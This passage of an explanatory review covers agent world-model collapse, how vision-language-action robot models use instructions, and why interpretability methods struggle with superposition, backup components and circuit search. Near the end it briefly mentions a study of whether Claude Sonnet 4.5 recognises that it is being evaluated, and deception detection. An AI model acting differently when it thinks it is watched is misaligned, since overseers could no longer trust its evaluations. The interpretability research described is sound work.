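| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid figures come from 100 maps, so the smaller gains there could be due to chance. The controller replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement. The probe was also trained on correct values, so the models had outside help. Even so, the results suggest that some bad decisions can be corrected without giving the agent any new information about its surroundings.

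### When the agent loses track

In the grid task, the prompt gave the agent an up-to-date map. Many open-ended tasks don't provide one, so the agent has to track changes itself. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) examines what happens as this tracking becomes harder.

Song and Cai built three simulated environments. In the first, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the second, it finds its way through doors that depend on keys and switches. In the third, it calls software tools whose inputs come from earlier calls. To raise the load, they set state size (the number of things the agent has to track) to 5, 10, 20 or 40, and varied state dependency (the number of conditions that must hold before an action is valid) from 1 to 6. They ran each combination 100 times in their main experiment.

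The agent keeps a written record of the environment's state. One call to the model reads the record and chooses an action, and another updates the record with the result. The simulator knows the true state, so Song and Cai could score the record after every step. They counted it as having failed at the first step where

average agreement with the true state over the last h steps < 1/2

Here h is a fixed window. They compared this step with the agent's first invalid action, such as trying to open a door without its key.

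Success fell steeply as the load grew. In the object-moving environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with state size 5 and never with 20 or more. A finer search at the lowest dependency found its limit at about 14. The limit was about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai write that stronger models reach their limits at larger state sizes, but GPT-4o mini had a higher limit than the larger GPT-4o, so general strength doesn't predict the order well.

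Song and Cai call the drop a phase transition, by analogy with boiling water, and argue that gradually accumulating errors would cause a smoother decline. But accumulating errors can also cause a steep drop. If a task needs 40 correct steps and errors are independent, lowering the accuracy per step from 99% to 95% cuts success from 67% to 13%, which exceeds the 30-point drop they required as evidence of a cliff. The collapse is real in these environments, but its steepness doesn't show that the agent's tracking has a sudden breaking point.

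The order of failures is more informative. Among failed runs near the limit that had both a record failure and an invalid action, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71–78%, depending on the environment and model. Both happened at the same step in 22–26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. The average decline was less clear-cut, since the record still matched the true state at 63–73% two steps before the first invalid action.

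This supports the view that agents often take invalid actions because they have lost track of their surroundings. However, the model chooses its actions by reading the record, so the design itself makes errors in the record likely to come before invalid actions. Researchers could test the cause directly by correcting the record just before the expected failure and seeing whether the agent recovers.

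Song and Cai's measure also misses some planning failures. An agent that walks back and forth between two rooms takes only valid actions, as many of the looping agents in Luo and colleagues' grid did. Its plan could fail long before its record of the rooms becomes inaccurate. An agent can therefore fail because its record of the world is wrong or because it chooses badly when the relevant information is available. Better memory might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

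### What moves a robot arm

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of them use a vision-language model to process the inputs and a smaller network, the action expert, to produce the movements. Several 2026 studies examine π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that learned from human video, after it was fine-tuned on simulated tasks.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether such models represent a task or a path to a fixed place. They recorded the hidden states in π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the robot followed the path from the recorded task. The effect was weaker in two other models, at 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52% for SmolVLA.

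They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, with the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the copied late hidden states, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. This is good evidence that these states specify a location in space rather than a general goal such as "pick up the block".

Without the copied states, the arm went to the object's new location, so the result doesn't show that the model normally ignores where things are. The copied states had been computed from images of the old scene and would naturally contain the old position. Grant and colleagues argue that this dependence on coordinates explains why such models fail when someone moves an object slightly in a benchmark. That is plausible, but the failure could also begin earlier, when the model interprets the image.

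They also removed the instruction to see how much the models depend on language. In one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the objects in view usually make the task clear. In another, the scene leaves the goal ambiguous:

| Model | Clear from the scene | Ambiguous scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
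| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |

The figures are success rates with the correct instruction and with no instruction. Most of the models need language mainly when the image doesn't reveal the task. SmolVLA was an exception. Without an instruction, its success rate fell from 89% to zero even on the clearer tasks.

A model can need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Yet probes on the late layers could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so that information was available there too.

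### How an instruction reaches the action

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traced how each input affects the robot's movements by blocking attention between them. When π0.5's action expert could not read the image positions, the success rate fell to 0–4% on all four sets of LIBERO tasks. When it could not read the text positions, the success rate stayed at 96% or above on three sets but fell to 39% on the set with the longest tasks.

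In π0.5, image and text positions exchange information before the model produces an action. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange, success on the ambiguous tasks fell from 96% to 11.5%. Much of the instruction's effect therefore seems to reach the action through the hidden states at image positions, which have already absorbed some of the text.

OpenVLA, an older model, works differently. Blocking its access to the prompt while it produced actions reduced success to zero on every set, while blocking its access to the image left success rates between 1% and 44%. The prompt includes a fixed template as well as the instruction, so this result doesn't show how much the meaning of the words matters.

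*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tests how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 respond when specific parts of an instruction are changed. Replacing a word with a synonym or naming an object that wasn't there had comparatively little effect inside the action expert, while reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect. These models are therefore sensitive to some words, but the researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they did not test whether the robot would go to the correct side.

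Their results for π0.5 also depend on the method. They first used a fast approximation to estimate the effect of patching each layer, then patched some of the layers to measure the actual effect. The estimated and measured effects correlated closely for GR00T (0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the approximation got the sign of the effect wrong.

These models had all been fine-tuned on small sets of scenes where the layout often reveals the task. A model can score well in such training without relying much on the instructions, so the results may not apply to a robot model with broader training, such as the one Ai and colleagues tested in unfamiliar homes.

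### Reading a robot's progress

A robot that has stopped making progress may need help, so a signal of how far it has got would be useful. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for one in π0.5. They defined the remaining part of a task at step t of a successful run with T steps as

τ = 1 − t/T

A linear probe on an early layer explained 95% of the variation in τ, but changing the object named in the instruction barely changed the probe's output. The probe was tracking how the scene looked at each stage, regardless of whether the robot was following the instruction.

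They trained a second probe, on a later layer, with examples of mismatched instructions labelled as no progress. Its output changed with the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs. The labels were rough because progress is hard to define for a task the robot isn't attempting.

The policy itself was no more sensitive to language. In a fruit-picking task, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different fruit on the table, and the robot still reached for the original in all ten trials. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of two objects, it grasped the correct one in only three of 18 trials.

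Steering along the progress direction also failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed an early hidden state so that the probe at that layer predicted more progress on the task, but the predictions of probes on later layers did not change, and the robot did not switch to the movements of a later stage. They tried only one direction, layer and size of change, so other edits might work. Luo and colleagues similarly found that steering along a probe's direction did little to change the agent's choice.

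Engineers can still use a signal that doesn't control the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's reading with the progress expected by that time, and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind. They tested this on runs in which blur, noise, a colour shift or an obstruction spoiled the camera image. When a normal run was paired with a disturbed one, the disturbed run had the higher alarm score 96% of the time, although the method had never been exposed to such disturbances. The best detector trained on two of the four kinds of disturbance scored 89% on the other two.

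## Why complex models resist systematic explanation

An engineer can use a warning signal without knowing how a robot chooses its movements, but to explain an ability, researchers have to find the parts of the model that produce it, work out how they interact, and check that the explanation holds on new inputs. They can read every weight and hidden state, but the way these numbers work together makes the ability hard to explain.

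### More features than numbers

Few neurons in GPT-2 (single units in its feed-forward networks) seem to stand for just one concept, which makes the model harder to explain. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to write short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice.

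One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its hidden state has numbers. The smallest useful example has three features in a hidden state of two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The simplest way to read a feature's strength is to take the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings for the other two:

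| Active features | Hidden state | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network can recover it correctly by discarding the negative readings. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. This interference matters little if features are rare. If each feature is independently active on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one, compared with a third if each is active on 30% of tokens. A hidden state with thousands of numbers has room for far more directions that barely overlap.

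A neuron that carries only the first number responds to all three features, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both affect the first number, yet they don't interfere because they are at right angles.

The main reply to superposition is the sparse autoencoder, the one-model version of a crosscoder. It describes each hidden state h with a few directions a_i from a dictionary longer than the hidden state, by making this quantity small:

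|h − Σ f_i·a_i|² + λ·Σ f_i

The strengths f_i can't be negative, and λ sets the penalty for using them. Given the hidden state (0.5, 0.87) and the three directions above, this method finds a and b at nearly full strength, which the dot products could not do. When all three features are active, the hidden state is zero, so the method finds none of them.

The result also depends on which directions the dictionary contains. In this example a + b has length 1, so a dictionary with a fourth direction, d = a + b, can describe the same state with a total strength of 1 instead of 2, and the penalty is lower. If a means "red" and b means "fruit", the description will contain "red fruit" instead of "red" and "fruit". This description is accurate and sparse, but it divides up the hidden state differently from the model.

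Choices like this may explain some of the trouble described in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. Features were also vaguer than their labels. One labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

Dictionaries of learned features also lose information. In 2024, OpenAI replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, that is an increase of only about 12% in the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. A reconstruction can therefore be close on average and still lose much of what makes a strong model better than a weaker one.

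Rare features are the easiest to miss. Omitting a feature that is active on one token in 100 million adds almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary of limited size will probably leave it out. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that much of a network may be unobservable "dark matter".

In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the premise that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the argument in a review, *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata thinks that most apparently polysemantic neurons have one central concept with offshoots. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A well-known image neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata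 estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

This is a large change from the 1.7% for GPT-2, but Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't comparable. They come from different models, and the older one measures how well an explanation predicts activity. Someone looking hard enough for a unifying concept may find one in almost any list of examples. A stricter test would fix the explanation first and then use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. If Cammarata's neurons pass this test, researchers may need dictionaries much less than they thought.

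### Backups

Even when a model's features are clear, removing a component may fail to show what it does. Suppose attention head A adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later head B adds 1 only if A has not. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 1 because the other head adds 1. A researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the score to zero.

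Something similar happens in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues, who introduced this task in 2022, found three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little made up for the loss.

Testing heads in groups reveals backups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-J's 448 heads form about 100,000 pairs, 15 million triples and 1.7 billion groups of four. Researchers can avoid much of this search by holding the later heads at their normal outputs while removing an earlier one. In the example, B then stays at zero when they remove A, and the score falls by the full amount A contributed. The test measures A's direct contribution, but it puts the network in a state it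 would never reach by itself.

If researchers already suspect that a small set of components is responsible for a behaviour, they can test that set thoroughly. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a given set. The time needed to check this grows steeply with the size of the set but not with the size of the whole network, and a set of ten components has only 1,024 combinations.

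Redundancy makes it unclear what an explanation should include. If a model has a backup component that does nothing on an ordinary run, an explanation of ordinary behaviour can leave it out. But an explanation meant to help engineers remove an ability has to include the backup, because the ability will survive if they remove only the main component.

### Several explanations that fit

Two circuits can reproduce the same behaviour by different methods. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Six components compute

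v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

and the network combines all six with ⊕. Everything except v₁ cancels out, so the output is always x₂. Many smaller circuits in this network give the same output:

| Components | Computation | How minimal the circuit is |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₆ | x₂ ⊕ 0 | Removing v₁ breaks it, but v₆ is superfluous (quasi-minimal) |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ | Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't (locally minimal) |
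| v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) | No smaller part of it works (subset-minimal) |
| v₁ | x₂ | No circuit in the network has fewer components (cardinally minimal) |

A researcher who found v₂ and v₄ would report that the network uses x₁ in computing its answer, while one who found v₁ would report that it does not use x₁. Both circuits are correct on every input, and neither has an unnecessary part. Choosing the smaller circuit is a reasonable convention, but the full network runs all six components.

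Showing that a network carries out an algorithm raises a similar problem. In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers use a trained function, the alignment map, to match each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network's hidden states. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if the matching variable had changed in the same way.

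Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can fit the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues then proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, if the alignment map between the algorithm and the network can be arbitrarily complex.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that at every layer some hidden state leads to each possible output. Finally, the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the hidden state identifies the input. The map can then in effect look up the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and supply a hidden state that produces the required output, so the map performs the computation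 that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce such maps. For the task about Mary and John, they used an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, replacing this variable changed the output exactly as it would in the algorithm. The procedure also worked, though less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

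These scores come from examples held out of the map's training, so simple memorisation doesn't explain them. But the theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm in another task, even the complex maps stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small.

An obvious fix is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained Pythia model, so they did distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But this restriction may also rule out valid matches. In a small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at the first, while complex maps worked at every layer. The network may store the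 variable in a non-linear form at the third layer, or the complex map may be computing the variable itself. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights is a useful check, because a match that also appears there isn't evidence of what the model learned in training.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A model with 448 heads has about 7 × 10^134 possible sets of heads, so researchers can't try them all. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this search, and proved that many useful questions about circuits are NP-hard, including whether a network contains a working circuit below a given size. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

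Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within a fixed factor of its size. Counting the circuits that work is intractable too, so researchers can't easily find out how many competing explanations there are.

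The difficulty depends on how many inputs the circuit has to match the network on. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking that it matches on every input is itself a hard problem. This helps explain why a circuit that looks right on test examples can fail on other inputs.

A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. One method is to put the components in some order and remove the first k. The behaviour is present when k = 0 and absent when every component is removed, so at some value of k, removing one more component breaks it. A binary search finds such a point in about 10 checks for 1,000 components. The circuit left just before that break works on the chosen input and contains one component that it demonstrably needs, but the rest may be superfluous, like v₆.

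A common automated method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that changes the behaviour only slightly. It needs about 1,000 checks for 1,000 components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it often gives useful results but also leaves in parts that do nothing.

All these proofs concern the worst case in networks made only of feed-forward layers. Trained models might have a regular structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

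Hadad and colleagues tried to get stronger guarantees by making each check stricter. They placed a circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used verification software to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a small region around the test images. They compared these circuits with ones that had passed a check only on sampled inputs:

| Images | Time, sampled | Time, verified | Components, sampled | Components, verified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
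|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on at least one input very close to those they had passed, while all of the verified circuits held and were only slightly larger.

A stricter check can also make the search more reliable. In the six-component example, v₁ works alone but stops working when v₂ joins it, so a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues proved that if a circuit must tolerate a wide enough range of values for the components outside it, adding components never breaks a working circuit, so removing them one by one always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

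The same condition lets researchers calculate a lower bound on the size of a circuit. Suppose the behaviour fails when component 5 is removed, and also when components 3 and 7 are removed together. Any working circuit must then contain component 5 and at least one of the other two, so it has at least two components. A main head and its backup are a pair like components 3 and 7. Hadad and colleagues searched for sets of up to three components whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. In some runs, the resulting lower bound equalled the size of the circuit they had found, which proved that no smaller one existed.

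These were small image networks, and current verification software can't handle the largest models. For those, researchers still have to rely on samples.

### Many steps and changing parts

Most circuit methods explain a single prediction, but an agent makes thousands. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about one prompt in four. If each prediction had the same independent chance of being explained, researchers could explain ten in a row about once in a million attempts.

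One way to shorten a description of a model's activations is to cover longer stretches of text at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which are applied to the average over a turn of conversation instead of to individual tokens. Anthropic asked readers to treat this work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Averaging loses the order of events, so a model that checks its work and then submits it could have nearly the same average as one that submits first and checks afterwards.

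An agent's actions also change what it sees next:

action_t = model(observation_t, memory_t)

observation_(t+1) = environment(state_t, action_t)

Most interpretability methods explain only a model's immediate output, so they are hard to apply to long runs in open-world environments. Suppose researchers patch a hidden state at step 3, and the agent goes through the left door instead of the right. By step 40 it has seen different rooms and written different notes, so researchers can no longer compare the patched and unpatched runs step by step. Any difference in the result combines the direct effect of the patch with the effects of everything that followed.

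In a simulator, researchers can reduce the problem by saving the environment's state and running it forward many times, with and without the patch. They can then measure how much the patch changes the chance of reaching the goal, even though no two runs match step by step. This doesn't show how the patch causes that change. Researchers can also rarely use this method with live websites or physical robots, which can't be reset exactly.

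Some causes of emergent capabilities lie outside the model, such as the notes that GLM-5.3-Flash agents received from DeepSeek agents in Minecraft. A complete explanation of GLM-5.3-Flash's weights would leave out what those notes contributed.

The parts of a model that perform a computation can also change from one token to the next. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A layer that has 256 experts and uses eight at a time has about 410 trillion possible selections. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore run through experts that the model doesn't use on the next. Cammarata reports that individual neurons are about as easy to understand in these models as in ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that researchers can follow a computation when the selection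 of experts changes.

Images add a further complication because information moves between positions. A researcher who traced only the text positions in π0.5 would miss the part of an instruction's effect that passes through the image positions.

### What would count as an explanation

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on complexity science to define a new ability as emergent only if the model has reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description. That description must predict behaviour without the lower-level details. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and mass without following any molecules.

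For a model, let h be its hidden states, y its behaviour, and z a much smaller set of variables calculated from h. The description succeeds if

P(y | z) ≈ P(y | h)

so that anyone who knows z gains little by also knowing h.

The network that learned to add modulo 113 nearly meets this standard, because a sum of five cosines describes how it chooses among 113 answers. OthelloGPT is more contentious. Krakauer and colleagues call its internal board a possible example, but object that many separate rules may produce it and that the evidence for its causal role is weak. Both objections seem too strong for the model trained on random games, because many rules can together produce a usable board, and altering that board changed the model's moves. The model trained on championship games fails the standard because it didn't treat identical boards alike.

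Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason to expect that many abilities will have no short description. All the molecules in a gas follow the same few laws, whereas training adjusts every weight in a language model individually to fit a complicated body of text. If a model has learned the capitals of 200 countries, the shortest accurate description of that knowledge may be a list of all 200, though there could still be a simple account of how the model looks them up.

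One way to explain a model's answer is to trace every component that contributes to it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that even in simple contexts, a faithful description of the mechanisms seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Krakauer and colleagues cite this as an example of "Rube Goldberg logic", named after the cartoonist who drew needlessly elaborate machines. They point out that evolution has never selected language models for efficiency.

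The addition of 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how a short account differs from a full trace. In the short account, one path estimates the rough size of the answer and another computes the last digit. Researchers could test this account on new sums, since it predicts that an error in the estimate should leave the last digit correct. For example, if the estimate for 36 + 59 is ten too high, the model should answer 105 instead of 95. A full trace shows which features carried the estimate in this sum and where to intervene to change it, but not whether the model would use the same method for 47 + 38.

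A short description of an agent's behavior leaves out exceptions. If it predicts 99.9% of the agent's actions, it will still miss about ten in a run of 10,000, and those may be the ones that matter most for safety. A full trace includes the exceptions, but it is long, and researchers have to repeat it for each new prompt. The choice between them depends on whether researchers want to forecast an ability in the next model or find out why the current one deleted a file.

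Some laboratories no longer wait for either kind of explanation to be complete. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team now judges its work by testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated. A method can pass such a test without explaining the rest of the model. These tests also help researchers spot elegant feature maps that aren't useful. According to the Astral Codex Ten guide, dictionaries have generally done no better than simpler methods on tasks such as lie detection.

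Cammarata argues the opposite, that mapping the whole network may be easier than isolating one concept such as deception. Understanding one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata calls that idea highly speculative. In a model the size of Qwen3-32B, the unexplained 2–4% is still tens of thousands of neuron poles. Labelling the rest would not by itself show which of them work together when the model solves a problem that smaller models can't.
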